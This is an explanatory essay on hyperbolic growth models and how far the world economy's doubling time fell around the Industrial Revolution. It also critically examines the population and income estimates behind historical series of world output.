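# Hyperbolic growth and the Industrial Revolution: how fast the world economy's doubling time fell, and what that implies for future growth

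## What is a doubling time, and what makes growth hyperbolic?

For most of the last ten thousand years, the world economy grew so slowly that its output took centuries to double. It now doubles in about twenty years. The change came in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, the shift from farming and hand production to machines and fossil fuel that began in Britain in the late 1700s. Economists agree that growth sped up but disagree about whether it had been speeding up all along. This matters for forecasts because a trend that ran for ten thousand years is a better reason to expect another acceleration than a single break is. The question has recently drawn more attention because some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise the growth rate by as much as industry did.

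### Output, output per person and the frontier

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Statisticians adjust it for inflation and convert each country's output at purchasing power parity, using exchange rates at which the same basket of goods costs the same everywhere, so that a haircut in Lagos counts for as much as a haircut in Zurich. To calculate world growth, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights each economy's growth rate by its share of world output at purchasing power parity. Its database covers 197 economies, according to its *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, which ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) calls sluggish.

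People often confuse GWP with world output per person or with output per person in frontier economies. World output per person is GWP divided by world population, so its growth rate is roughly that of GWP minus that of population. Frontier economies are the most productive countries, which cannot grow by copying richer ones. The United States is the usual example for the last two centuries. For longer periods, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses France as a proxy.

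Whether we measure total output or output per person can change the conclusion. Roodman puts growth in US output per person at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with little variation, while US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total US output grew by about 4.6% a year in the 1820s and 2.4% in the 2010s. The growth rate of total output therefore fell by almost half, even though output per person grew steadily. For the world as a whole, output per person can also grow faster than the frontier for decades while China and other poorer countries adopt what richer ones already use.

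The claim that growth has accelerated over thousands of years is about total output, as *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) specifies in a footnote. One reason to prefer total output is that new ideas come from the whole economy. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses gross world product (GWP) as the better indicator of the world's capacity to innovate.

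### From growth rates to doubling times

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential growth. Write y for output, t for time in years and s for a constant:

dy/dt = s·y

The left side is the amount that output gains per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is s however large the economy becomes. Starting from output y₀, the solution is y = y₀·e^(st). Output has doubled when e^(sT) = 2, and taking logarithms gives the doubling time for any growth rate g:

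T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.1-fold |
| 1% | 69 years | 2.7-fold |
| 3% | 23 years | 20-fold |
| 30% | 2.3 years | about ten-trillion-fold |

The formula can also convert a doubling time into a growth rate. By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, so it grew by about 3.6% a year on average. Writers on AI and growth begin to call growth explosive at roughly the rate in the last row of the table.

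Here g is a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant, whereas published figures compare one year with the next. The difference hardly matters at 3% but starts to matter at 30%. An economy that is 30% larger every year doubles in 2.6 years, while one growing at a continuous rate of 30% doubles in 2.3.

### Growth that feeds on size

Hyperbolic growth needs one change to the equation:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

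Dividing by y again gives a growth rate of s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, determines how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. As the economy gets larger, growth stays exponential if B is zero, slows if B is negative, and speeds up if B is positive.

Suppose the world were split into two equal halves with no contact between them. Under exponential growth, if the undivided world grew at 2%, each half would still grow at 2%. Under hyperbolic growth with B = 1, each half would grow only half as fast, at 1%. Size matters in the hyperbolic case because people interact, for instance by copying one another's inventions. Roodman traces this reasoning to a 1960 paper on population by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues.

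Now follow the doublings. When output has doubled, the growth rate has risen by a factor of 2^B. The same holds at every matching point along the way, so the second doubling is a replay of the first at 2^B times the speed, and it takes 2^(-B) times as long. The third takes 2^(-B) times as long as the second, and so on. If the next doubling takes T years, all the doublings still to come take

T + T·2^(-B) + T·2^(-2B) + … = T / (1 − 2^(-B))

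Successive doubling times form a geometric series with a ratio below one, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. The table assumes the next doubling takes 20 years and compares exponential growth with hyperbolic growth at B = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to output, and at B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE.

| | Exponential (B = 0) | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
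|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2nd | 20 | 13.7 | 10 |
| 3rd | 20 | 9.3 | 5 |
| 4th | 20 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 5th | 20 | 4.4 | 1.25 |
| All doublings together | no limit | 63 years | 40 years |

With B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the doubling times add up to 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40 years. With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(-0.55), or about 0.683, times as long as the last, and the total is 20/0.317, or about 63 years. The total is finite even when the scale effect is weak. At B = 0.1, it is about 300 years.

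The T in this series differs from the doubling time in the previous section. The formula ln 2/g gives the time the next doubling would take if growth stayed at today's rate, g. Under hyperbolic growth the rate rises along the way, so the doubling takes less time. Solving the equation exactly puts the end date 1/(B·g) years from now. For an economy growing at 3% a year, ln 2/g gives a doubling time of 23 years. With B = 0.55, the next doubling would actually take 19 years, and the whole infinite series of doublings would take 61. With B = 1, these times would be 17 and 33 years.

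### What the infinity means

Mathematicians call that end date a finite-time singularity. Writing t_c for it, the solution of the hyperbolic equation is

y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(-1/B)

and for B = 1 this is one divided by a multiple of the time remaining, which is the curve called a hyperbola. As t approaches t_c, output passes every finite level.

No real economy does this. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they picked the day as a joke. That date has now passed, but the curve had stopped fitting the data long before, since world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half.

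The sensible reading is that the model must stop working at some point before t_c. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve AI, where the same equation appears. He compares it with exponential curves for things that compound at first and later level off. People still accept the exponential as an account of the early part even though it fails later. A hyperbola that fits for only a few more decades might still cover an enormous range of output. One reason the model would fail, according to Roodman, is that it assumes each innovation spreads around the globe at once. Real innovations take time to adopt, and with any fixed delay, output gets very large without reaching infinity. The singularity is therefore not a forecast of infinite wealth, though the absurdity of infinite wealth doesn't rule out that growth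 followed the curve in the past.

Growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching a singularity. In Ord's example, dy/dt = y·log(y), each doubling of output adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. Successive doubling times are then roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so output never becomes infinite. Falling doubling times therefore indicate hyperbolic growth only if they fall by a constant factor with each doubling of output.

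### Why people and output once grew together

Before about 1800, growth in world output was mostly growth in the number of people. The standard explanation goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who published it in 1798. Economists call an economy that fits this explanation Malthusian.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, model a Malthusian economy with a fixed amount of land, X. With technology A and L workers, income per worker is (A·X/L)^α, where α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker lowers the average. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income on raising children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so the number of children per adult is γ/ρ times income. Population holds steady when each adult raises exactly one child (the model gives each child a single parent), which happens when income equals ρ/γ. Better technology does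 not change this income level. It only raises the population, which settles at a level proportional to A·X.

Suppose a better plough doubles A, and α is 0.5. Income per worker rises by 41%. Adults now raise 1.41 children each, so the next generation is 41% larger, and crowding reverses part of the income gain. After four generations the population is 92% larger than at the start and income is about 2% higher. Eventually the population doubles and income returns to its original level. A plague has the opposite effect. The Black Death cut the population, so the survivors had more land each and grew richer, but population growth over the following generations wore the gain away.

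To test this, Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A larger population may itself produce more inventions, so a simple correlation between technology and population would not show which caused the other. They instead used how early each region took up farming as a proxy for its later technology, and traced that timing to how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication the region happened to have. Places with better technology or better land had markedly denser populations, but their incomes were not detectably higher. The estimated effect on income was about a tenth of the effect on density. The income result is less certain than the density result, because estimates of income in the year 1 are very rough and rough data can hide a real difference.

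The Malthusian pull toward equilibrium was also slow and easily disturbed. According to *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* (2016), climate, migration, disease and war often kept early populations far from that equilibrium. Population and output therefore moved together over centuries, but much less reliably over a decade or a reign.

This link makes it possible to estimate ancient output. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson measures world output directly as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

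The link broke in the last two centuries. Income per person rose about tenfold, Ashraf and Galor estimate, and people in most of the world had fewer children as they grew richer.

### The Industrial Revolution and its technologies

Historians usually date Britain's Industrial Revolution to between about 1760 and 1840. The date for the world as a whole is later and less precise. In *a note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and long-run growth, dates the start of the modern phase of fast growth to about 200 years ago.

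Steam power, the technology most people associate with the Industrial Revolution, is a standard example of a general-purpose technology. The term comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), which defines it as a technology that many industries use, that has a lot of room to improve, and that makes research in those industries more productive as it improves. A better steam engine, for example, leads to better pumps, mills, ships and locomotives, though somebody still has to invent each of them. The paper's other examples are the electric motor and the computer. A power loom doesn't qualify because it transforms little besides weaving. The definition doesn't require a technology to raise the growth rate of the whole economy, so a general-purpose technology may only keep growth going at its existing pace.

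There are three main descriptions of how growth reached that pace. In the first, the hyperbolic trend, the growth rate has risen with the size of the world economy since at least the start of farming, and the Industrial Revolution was one stretch of that rise. In the second, Hanson's sequence of growth modes, history consists of long periods of roughly constant exponential growth (hunting, then farming, then industry), each much faster than the one before. In the third, the one-off transition, which Garfinkel contrasts with the hyperbolic trend, growth went from slow to fast once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, with no earlier trend of acceleration.

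## How far did the world's doubling time fall?

The world economy's doubling time fell about fifteenfold, from roughly 260 years during 1500–1700 to 18 years in the second half of the twentieth century. With an earlier starting point the fall is forty- or sixtyfold, and with a later one it is sevenfold. Most of these numbers come from a series of world output that the economist Brad De Long compiled in 1998. Hanson used the same series to estimate his growth modes. Before 1820, the series contains much less information than its length suggests.

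### People multiplied by income

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, multiplied world population by average income. He used population figures that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993: 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000 and 900 million in 1800. These figures are rough, and although De Long remarks that the other long-run estimates mostly agree with them, that agreement doesn't make them correct.

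Income was harder to estimate. From 1820 on, De Long could use the estimates of Angus Maddison, an economic historian who spent decades reconstructing national accounts. Maddison used the 1990 international dollar, which buys what a US dollar bought in the United States in 1990. For earlier dates, De Long had no world estimates that he trusted, so he inferred income from population.

De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster as people got richer. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and a straight line through the data explained 84% of the variation. This is what we should expect in a Malthusian economy, so he assumed that the same line held in earlier centuries and used it to infer income from population growth. For the ages before farming, when population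 hardly grew, the method gives about $340 per person a year. For a century in which population grew by 0.1% a year, it gives roughly $117 more.

De Long admitted this when he reprinted the paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), writing that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". He defends his estimates by arguing that a well-fed preindustrial population can roughly double every generation, growing about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. From 5000 BCE to 1345 the world's population grew by 0.07% a year, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. Skeletal evidence supports this, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches both today and among the hunter-gatherers who came before farming.

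This is good evidence that people were poor, but much weaker evidence about whether they were slightly less poor in 1500 than in 1000, which we need to know to estimate a growth rate. Because De Long infers income from population, any error in the population figures enters the series twice. For example, Kremer's population estimate stays at 360 million from 1200 to 1300, so De Long's income per person falls from $386 to $331 over that century, a fall that isn't based on any wage or harvest records.

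De Long published three versions of the series. His preferred one combines the backward projection with an adjustment for new kinds of goods, which applies from 1800 on. A second version, which he calls "ex-Nordhaus", leaves out the adjustment, so its growth rates before 1800 are the same.

The third version keeps the adjustment but replaces the projection with constant income per person until 1500 and slow growth after that. De Long based this on the assumptions Maddison favoured for 1500 to 1820, which were no growth in income per person in Asia and Africa, 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and 0.2% in Western Europe. In De Long's table, however, world income per person grows by 0.2% a year from 1500 to 1800, the same rate as Western Europe's. The world average should have been well below that, so the doubling time of about 180 years that this version implies for 1500 to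 1700 is probably too short.

### What new goods are worth

The usual way to measure growth over two centuries, which Maddison uses, is to value past goods at recent prices. This doesn't account for the goods that people in 1800 could not buy at any price, such as refrigerators and antibiotics. De Long writes that he would be very unhappy to keep his current income and pay current prices if he could buy only the kinds of things that people made before 1800, even though he would be no poorer by this measure.

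He took the point from the economist William Nordhaus, who had measured the problem for lighting in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1994). Nordhaus chose lighting because illumination has not changed since Babylonian times, while the means of producing it have changed completely. If a new lamp costs twice as much as a candle but gives twenty times as much light, the price of light has fallen by a factor of ten. A price index that simply adds the lamp to its basket when shops begin to sell it records no fall. Nordhaus compared the price of light with a conventional index and found that, since the beginning of the nineteenth century, the index had overstated the rise in price, and so understated the growth of output, by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

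Over two centuries, that is an error of 3 to 4 percentage points a year. But lighting is an extreme case. Bread and haircuts have changed far less, so we can't apply the factor to the whole economy.

De Long's own adjustment is much smaller. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods on sale. He estimated that three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on commodities that did not exist in 1800. If spending is spread evenly across goods and the old goods account for only a quarter of it, there must be four times as many goods as in 1800. So he multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by four, which in his tables adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth from 1800 to 2000.

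The factor of four depends heavily on the model. In the standard model, multiplying the number of goods by n multiplies real output by n^(1/(σ−1)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch between goods when prices change. De Long's rule is the case σ = 2. New goods add less when they replace old ones more easily, so four times as many goods would only double real output if σ is 3, and would multiply it by 1.4 if σ is 5.

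De Long himself calls the adjustment "somewhat arbitrary", which is one reason Toby Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, prefers the version without it. Newberry also objects that someone who grew up in 1800 would not miss goods that nobody had yet imagined, so the modern range of goods may not have made people's lives better. This objection seems weaker, because people get used to higher incomes too. It counts against treating output as a measure of happiness, and would apply to all growth since 1800.

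The version without new goods is still the better baseline for most purposes. Neither Maddison's estimates nor the IMF's published growth rates include a multiplier like De Long's, so only this version can be compared with them. However, it probably understates growth after 1800.

### The doubling times

Take the eighteenth century. Without the new-goods adjustment, De Long has world output rising from $370 billion in 1700 to $650 billion in 1800. The steps are:

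650.11 / 370.26 = 1.756

ln 1.756 = 0.563

0.563 / 100 years = 0.00563, or 0.563% a year

T = 0.693 / 0.00563 = 123 years

Including new goods adds about 0.7 percentage points to the growth rate for periods after 1800. For instance, it raises the 1850–1900 growth rate from 1.55% to 2.24% a year and shortens the doubling time from 45 years to 31.

The obvious check is the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. Its current database has figures for some countries as far back as the year 1, but Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* notes that the database's regional estimates start only in 1820. Adding up the earlier figures does not give a usable world total. Newberry reports that the sum jumps in about 1250 and then declines gradually until 1700, apparently because the regions covered are not the whole world. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* fills the gap by joining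 the modern data to Maddison's own older figures, and the last column below does the same.

From 1820 on, that column uses the world averages of income per person from Bolt and van Zanden's chapter for the OECD, which are based on the Maddison Project's 2020 release. Multiplying them by Kremer's population figures, interpolated for 1820, gives total output. Using the 2023 release would change little over the whole period. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that income per person in that release rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, or about 1.3% a year. The average rate in the 2020 release is the same up to 2016.

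| Period | De Long's figures, without new goods | De Long's figures, with new goods | Maddison's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 1,070 years | 1,070 years | 5,200 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 680 | 680 | 480 |
| 1500 to 1700 | 260 | 260 | 345 |
| 1700 to 1800 | 123 | 123 | 133 (to 1820) |
| 1800 to 1850 | 92 | 48 | 97 (from 1820) |
| 1850 to 1900 | 45 | 31 | 39 |
| 1900 to 1950 | 36 | 26 | 41 |
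| 1950 to 2000 | 18 | 15 | 17 |

The columns differ most over the first millennium. Maddison's estimate of the world economy is higher than De Long's in the year 1, $105 billion against $69 billion, and slightly lower in 1000. His figures therefore show almost no growth in between, and a doubling time five times as long as De Long's. When growth is this slow, modest differences in the estimated levels produce very large differences in the doubling time.

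Adjusting for new goods makes the most difference early in the nineteenth century, because an extra 0.7 percentage points almost doubles a growth rate of 0.75% but matters much less at 3.9%. With the adjustment, the doubling time falls at 1800 from 123 years to 48, rather than to 92. Part of that sudden drop comes from De Long's choice to start counting new goods in 1800, although printed books, pocket watches and many other things were new in earlier centuries. The column without the adjustment is therefore a better guide to how abruptly growth sped up.

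The Maddison figures also show no acceleration between the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, which included two world wars and the Great Depression. De Long used Maddison's estimates as they stood in 1995. Later revisions raised estimated growth in income per person before 1900 and lowered it afterwards.

### More people or richer people

The next table splits the growth in De Long's figures without new goods into population growth and growth in income per person. It also shows the Maddison Project's growth in income per person for the periods the project covers. All growth rates are percentages per year.

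| Period | Population | Income per person (De Long's figures) | Income per person (Maddison Project) | Population's share of growth in De Long's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | | 69% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | 93% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.18 | 0.09 | | 68% |
| 1700 to 1800 | 0.39 | 0.17 | | 69% |
| 1800 to 1850 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 (from 1820) | 77% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 39% |
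| 1900 to 1950 | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 45% |
| 1950 to 2000 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 2.17 | 47% |

Population growth accounts for at least two-thirds of economic growth in every period until 1850. Maddison likewise called growth before 1820 "largely extensive" in *The World Economy* (2003), meaning that it came mostly from more people and more land in use. The exact shares before 1820 deserve little weight because De Long inferred income from population. His figure of 0.17% a year for the eighteenth century mostly reflects accelerating population growth.

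After 1850, income per person grew at least five times as fast as before, and its growth has accounted for more than half of all economic growth since. People usually mean this speedup when they talk about the Industrial Revolution, and it comes surprisingly late in the world figures.

Britain's factories had been running for decades before the world's average income rose much, because growth varied widely by region. Between 1820 and 1850, according to Bolt and van Zanden, income per person grew by about 0.5% a year in Western Europe and 1.1% in what they call the Western Offshoots, chiefly the United States, Canada and Australia. In East Asia, which had a large share of the world's people, it fell by 0.6% a year. These figures are uncertain, since Bolt and van Zanden give five of the world's eight regions their lowest grade for data quality in 1820.

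Population growth still affected the doubling time after 1850. Between the first and second halves of the twentieth century, output growth rose from 1.9% to 3.9% a year, and faster population growth accounted for almost half of the increase. Had population kept growing at its earlier rate of 0.87% while incomes rose as they did, output would have doubled every 23 years instead of every 18. With no population growth at all, it would have taken 33 years. A good part of the fall in the doubling time therefore came from a long period in which death rates fell before birth rates did.

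### Fifteenfold, fortyfold or more

Dividing each early doubling time by the one for 1950 to 2000 shows how much the starting point matters.

| Starting period | De Long's figures, without new goods | De Long's figures, with new goods | Maddison's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 61-fold | 71-fold | 300-fold |
| 1000 to 1500 | 39-fold | 45-fold | 28-fold |
| 1500 to 1700 | 15-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold |
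| 1700 to 1800 | 7-fold | 8-fold | 8-fold |

The large numbers at the top are nearly worthless as measurements because they depend on guesses about the first millennium, when growth was also unusually slow. In De Long's series, output doubled about every 650 years between 1000 BCE and the year 1, faster than in the next thousand years. A comparison that starts in the year 1 therefore shows a larger fall in doubling time than one that starts in 1000 BCE.

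A better estimate is that the doubling time fell by a factor of 15 to 20. This compares the modern world with the last two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, and De Long's and Maddison's data give similar results. De Long's constant-income version gives a factor of 12, but it probably overstates growth after 1500.

However, the doubling time began to fall before steam-powered factories existed. It roughly halved from 260 years in 1500–1700 to 123 years in 1700–1800, and almost all of the eighteenth century's growth happened outside the few British industries that were mechanising. An estimate of the effect of industry alone should therefore start from the eighteenth-century doubling time, which later fell seven- or eightfold.

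Starting from 1500, most of the proportional fall in doubling time came after 1800, with a factor of 2.1 before that date and 7 after it. Starting from the year 1000, the factors are closer, at 5.5 and 7. Starting from the year 1, De Long's figures give a slightly larger factor before 1800 than after. But the earlier fall took many centuries, while the later one took two. In percentage points, most of the rise in the growth rate came after 1800 from any of these starting points. Growth rose from 0.06% a year in the first millennium to 0.56% in the eighteenth century, and then to 3.9%.

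The end date matters less, but it also affects the result. In De Long's figures without new goods, output doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 1970 and every 21 years between 1970 and 2000. The average of 18 years for 1950 to 2000 obscures the mid-century low. If the comparison ended with 1850 to 1900, the doubling time would have fallen only sixfold from its level in 1500 to 1700.

### The doubling time now

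World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to IMF figures reported by ABC News. At that rate it doubles in 20 years. The IMF forecasts growth of 3.1% in 2026 and, according to the Associated Press, 3.4% in 2027, which give doubling times of 23 and 21 years. The recovery in 2027 depends on oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resuming by March.

One year's growth is a poor guide to the doubling time, because a war or recession can add several years to it. World Bank estimates of world output rise by about 35% between 2015 and 2025, a period that includes the pandemic, which implies a doubling time of 23 years. A fair estimate for the present is 20 to 23 years. That is about the same as in the last three decades of the twentieth century, and well above the 15 years of the 1950s and 1960s.

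Individual economies are far from this average. At the growth rates the IMF expects for 2026, India's output would double in 10 years, China's in 16, the United States' in 30 and the euro area's in 63.

Some accounts put the modern doubling time much higher. Basil Halperin, in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (2026), plots the doubling time of world output over the last million years and ends at "35 or so years". That figure is right for 2% annual growth, the rate at which output per person in the United States has grown for the last 150 years. World output grows faster, because the population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up.

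## How far can the figures before 1800 be trusted?

An error that would change today's doubling time by a few years could change an ancient doubling time by centuries. Errors in the ancient figures are likely, because nearly every estimate of world output before 1500 multiplies a guess at the population by an assumed income per person.

### One popular atlas

Most of the population figures come from one book, *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). It gives populations for the world's countries at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, in some cases starting in 400 BCE. Colin McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers.

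In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examined where the atlas's numbers came from. Its compilers admitted that for the Maghreb there is "really nothing on which to base any calculations before ...". For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on. They still gave early figures for both, and those for Burma begin in 400 BCE.

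Population estimates for countries with an early census were sometimes worked backwards from it. Estimates for countries without one were often based on a neighbour's, so Afghanistan has half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. Others were based on a judgement of what sort of economy a country had and how many people it could feed. Round numbers are also common. For example, the estimated population doubles between the years 1 and 1000 in 35% of the countries.

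England is one of the few places where we can check the atlas against something better. The historians Wrigley and Schofield started from the 1841 census and worked back to 1541 using estimates of births, deaths and migration. They estimate that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.5% a year from 1600 to 1650, shrank slightly over the next fifty years, and then grew by 0.26% a year until 1750. The atlas gives growth rates of 0.32%, 0.26% and 0.10% for the same periods, so it shows a steady slowdown instead of a stop and a recovery. Its figures for most other countries may be less accurate still, since England is one of the best-documented countries in the world.

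The atlas gives figures for much of Africa and some other places only by region. Economists have sometimes added to the problem by splitting these regions into modern countries to get more data points, which gives every country in a region the same growth rate. Ashraf and Galor's test of the Malthusian model relies on the atlas, and three-quarters of the Western Hemisphere countries in the test were split from regions in this way. When Guinnane dropped the split countries, the main effect stayed statistically significant, but its estimated size changed dramatically.

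World totals for earlier dates rest on even weaker evidence. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), the source of De Long's population figures, lists seven totals between 10,000 and 500 BCE, rising from 4 million to 100 million. The researcher Ben Garfinkel tried to trace them and concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Kremer's figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Newberry says that for the period before 10,000 BCE, McEvedy and Jones reasoned partly from how densely gorillas live today.

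Kremer took his three oldest figures from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who multiplied the inhabited area by a guess at population density. For 300,000 BCE, 85 million square kilometres at 0.012 people per square kilometre gives 1 million people. Roodman looked for better figures but found that one newer estimate, from 1984, seems to contain an arithmetic error. Its area times its density gives 9.65 million people, but the published figure is 0.5 million. Roodman therefore kept Deevey's figures.

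### Why the series agree

Where different authors' world totals overlap, they rarely differ by more than 30%, as Roodman notes. This agreement offers little reassurance, because the authors mostly adjusted one another's figures. In *Historical Population Estimates*, Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002) credit the mid-twentieth-century consensus on population since 1650 mainly to Walter Willcox, who particularly wanted to show that European expansion had made the world's population grow. They found that Willcox was the only author behind that consensus who listed and discussed his sources.

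McEvedy and Jones then took care to stay close to the earlier totals, so the agreement between the two sets of figures is, in Guinnane's words, "largely by construction". Kremer copied the atlas's figures, and De Long copied Kremer's. So did Jones (1999) in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, which presents a well-known model of very long-run growth. Roodman went back to the atlas directly. These four series therefore use mostly the same population figures before 1500.

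Maddison also used the atlas heavily, though he changed 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500 where he had newer research. Some changes were large, such as doubling Peru's population in 1000. For Africa, he preferred the atlas to older estimates because its compilers had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". Since he chose the African figures because they imply growth, they are poor evidence that growth occurred.

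The estimates also disagree for the year 1, the date that matters most. A U.S. Census Bureau table lists estimates of world population in that year ranging from 170 million to 400 million. The lowest figure comes from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and Kremer and De Long both use it. McEvedy and Jones defended it by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone expected.

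Kremer argues that any such smoothing would count against his theory that growth accelerates. This is true of figures interpolated between two dates, but not of the figure for the year 1, because if that figure is too low, growth looks slower before that date and faster after it.

### Four hundred dollars a year

The estimates of income per person rest on even thinner evidence. Where Maddison had no evidence, he usually assumed bare subsistence, which he put at $400 a year in 1990 prices, or about $1.10 a day. According to Brezis (2001), a review of the book where Maddison published these estimates, he used $400 for, for example, the Americas and the territory of the former Soviet Union from the first century to the end of the first millennium, and for Canada, Australia and New Zealand in 1500, 1600 and 1700. For Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, Maddison assumed growth of 0.17% a year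 from 1500 to 1820.

Brezis thought Maddison was the best person to make such guesses but worried that the first published guess would influence all later ones. This has happened at least once, since Roodman uses $400 for the whole world in 10,000 BCE.

Maddison's and De Long's estimates differ even on when people got richer. Maddison estimates that world income per person fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 in 1500. De Long's method gives $404, $494 and $512 for the same years, so most of the rise comes before 1000, when Maddison shows a fall. Roodman's interpolation, which assumes that income rises and falls with population, shows the average person getting slightly poorer between 1300 and 1400, although survivors of the Black Death probably got richer, at least in Europe.

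Guinnane reports that the economic historian Gregory Clark called the atlas's figures before 1820 "largely a work of imagination". Clark also believes that income per person hardly grew before 1800, so one can reject the figures and still accept the flat trend they show.

Some historians of the ancient world reject both. In Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, one of them objects that very little of what ancient people produced was sold for money, so GDP is the wrong measure. A forager in 10,000 BCE owned a handful of things made of stone, wood and hide. A typical Italian under Augustus lived in a sturdy brick building and owned several boxes of goods, which specialists had made from materials brought from hundreds of miles away. A measure that gives the two nearly the same income leaves out part of this difference. Population figures are no more reliable, since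 serious estimates differ threefold for the Roman Empire under Augustus and twentyfold for the Americas in 1492.

Book and Sword also disputes De Long's figure of 63 inches (160 cm) for the average height of preindustrial men. Studies of skeletons from premodern Europe and the Mediterranean mostly find 165 to 170 cm.

The best defence of the income figures is that subsistence limits how wrong they can be. People can't live for long on much less than $400 a year, and De Long argues that the average can't have been several times higher, because the population would then have grown faster. The lower limit is solid, but the upper one is weaker because many foraging and farming societies kept their birth rates down by custom, so their populations could have grown slowly even if people lived fairly comfortably.

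Suppose, generously, that income per person doubled between the years 1 and 1500. That is growth of 0.05% a year, tiny next to the modern rate of 2%. But it is nearly as fast as population growth over the same period, which the atlas puts at 0.06% a year. Adding the income growth would cut the doubling time of output from about 1,130 years to 650. So the defence is good enough to show that ancient growth was slow, but not to estimate its rate.

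Kremer's defence of the early population figures doesn't extend to doubling times either. He points out that the errors in the early growth rates are large in proportion but tiny in absolute terms. His growth rate for 300,000 to 25,000 BCE is 0.0004% a year, and if it were ten times too low, the true rate would still be only 0.004%. An error that small has little effect on his regressions, in which absolute errors count, but it would cut the doubling time from 158,000 years to 16,000.

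The Maddison Project has since replaced some of the assumptions with studies of single countries. Its series for France is strong from 1280 on because it uses a study of wages and prices based on sources such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. Such studies show that between 1300 and 1800, income per person in most European countries rose or fell noticeably in most years. But nobody has done the same for most of Asia, Africa or the Americas. There is no new world total for these centuries, so Roodman still had to build on Maddison's old one, which includes the $400 guesses.

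### Charcoal, genes and censuses

Archaeologists can date charcoal and bone by the radioactive carbon left in them. If more people leave more remains, the number of dated samples from each century shows roughly how population changed. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* uses this method and finds that human populations worldwide grew by about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years, a doubling time of about 1,700 years. Kremer's figures give an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1. The radiocarbon estimate is the nearest thing to an independent check on his figures, and it is close to their average.

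The same study finds that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with cemetery evidence, cited by Newberry, that birth rates rose sharply when people began to farm. Both could be true if more children also died.

Growth looks much less smooth in radiocarbon studies of single regions. Many show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming there. These bursts came at different times in different places. Hosner, Wagner and colleagues (2016) mapped 51,074 archaeological sites in China dating from about 8000 to 500 BCE and found that the north and the south changed at different times. Because a world total adds such bursts together, it can rise smoothly even if growth was uneven in every region.

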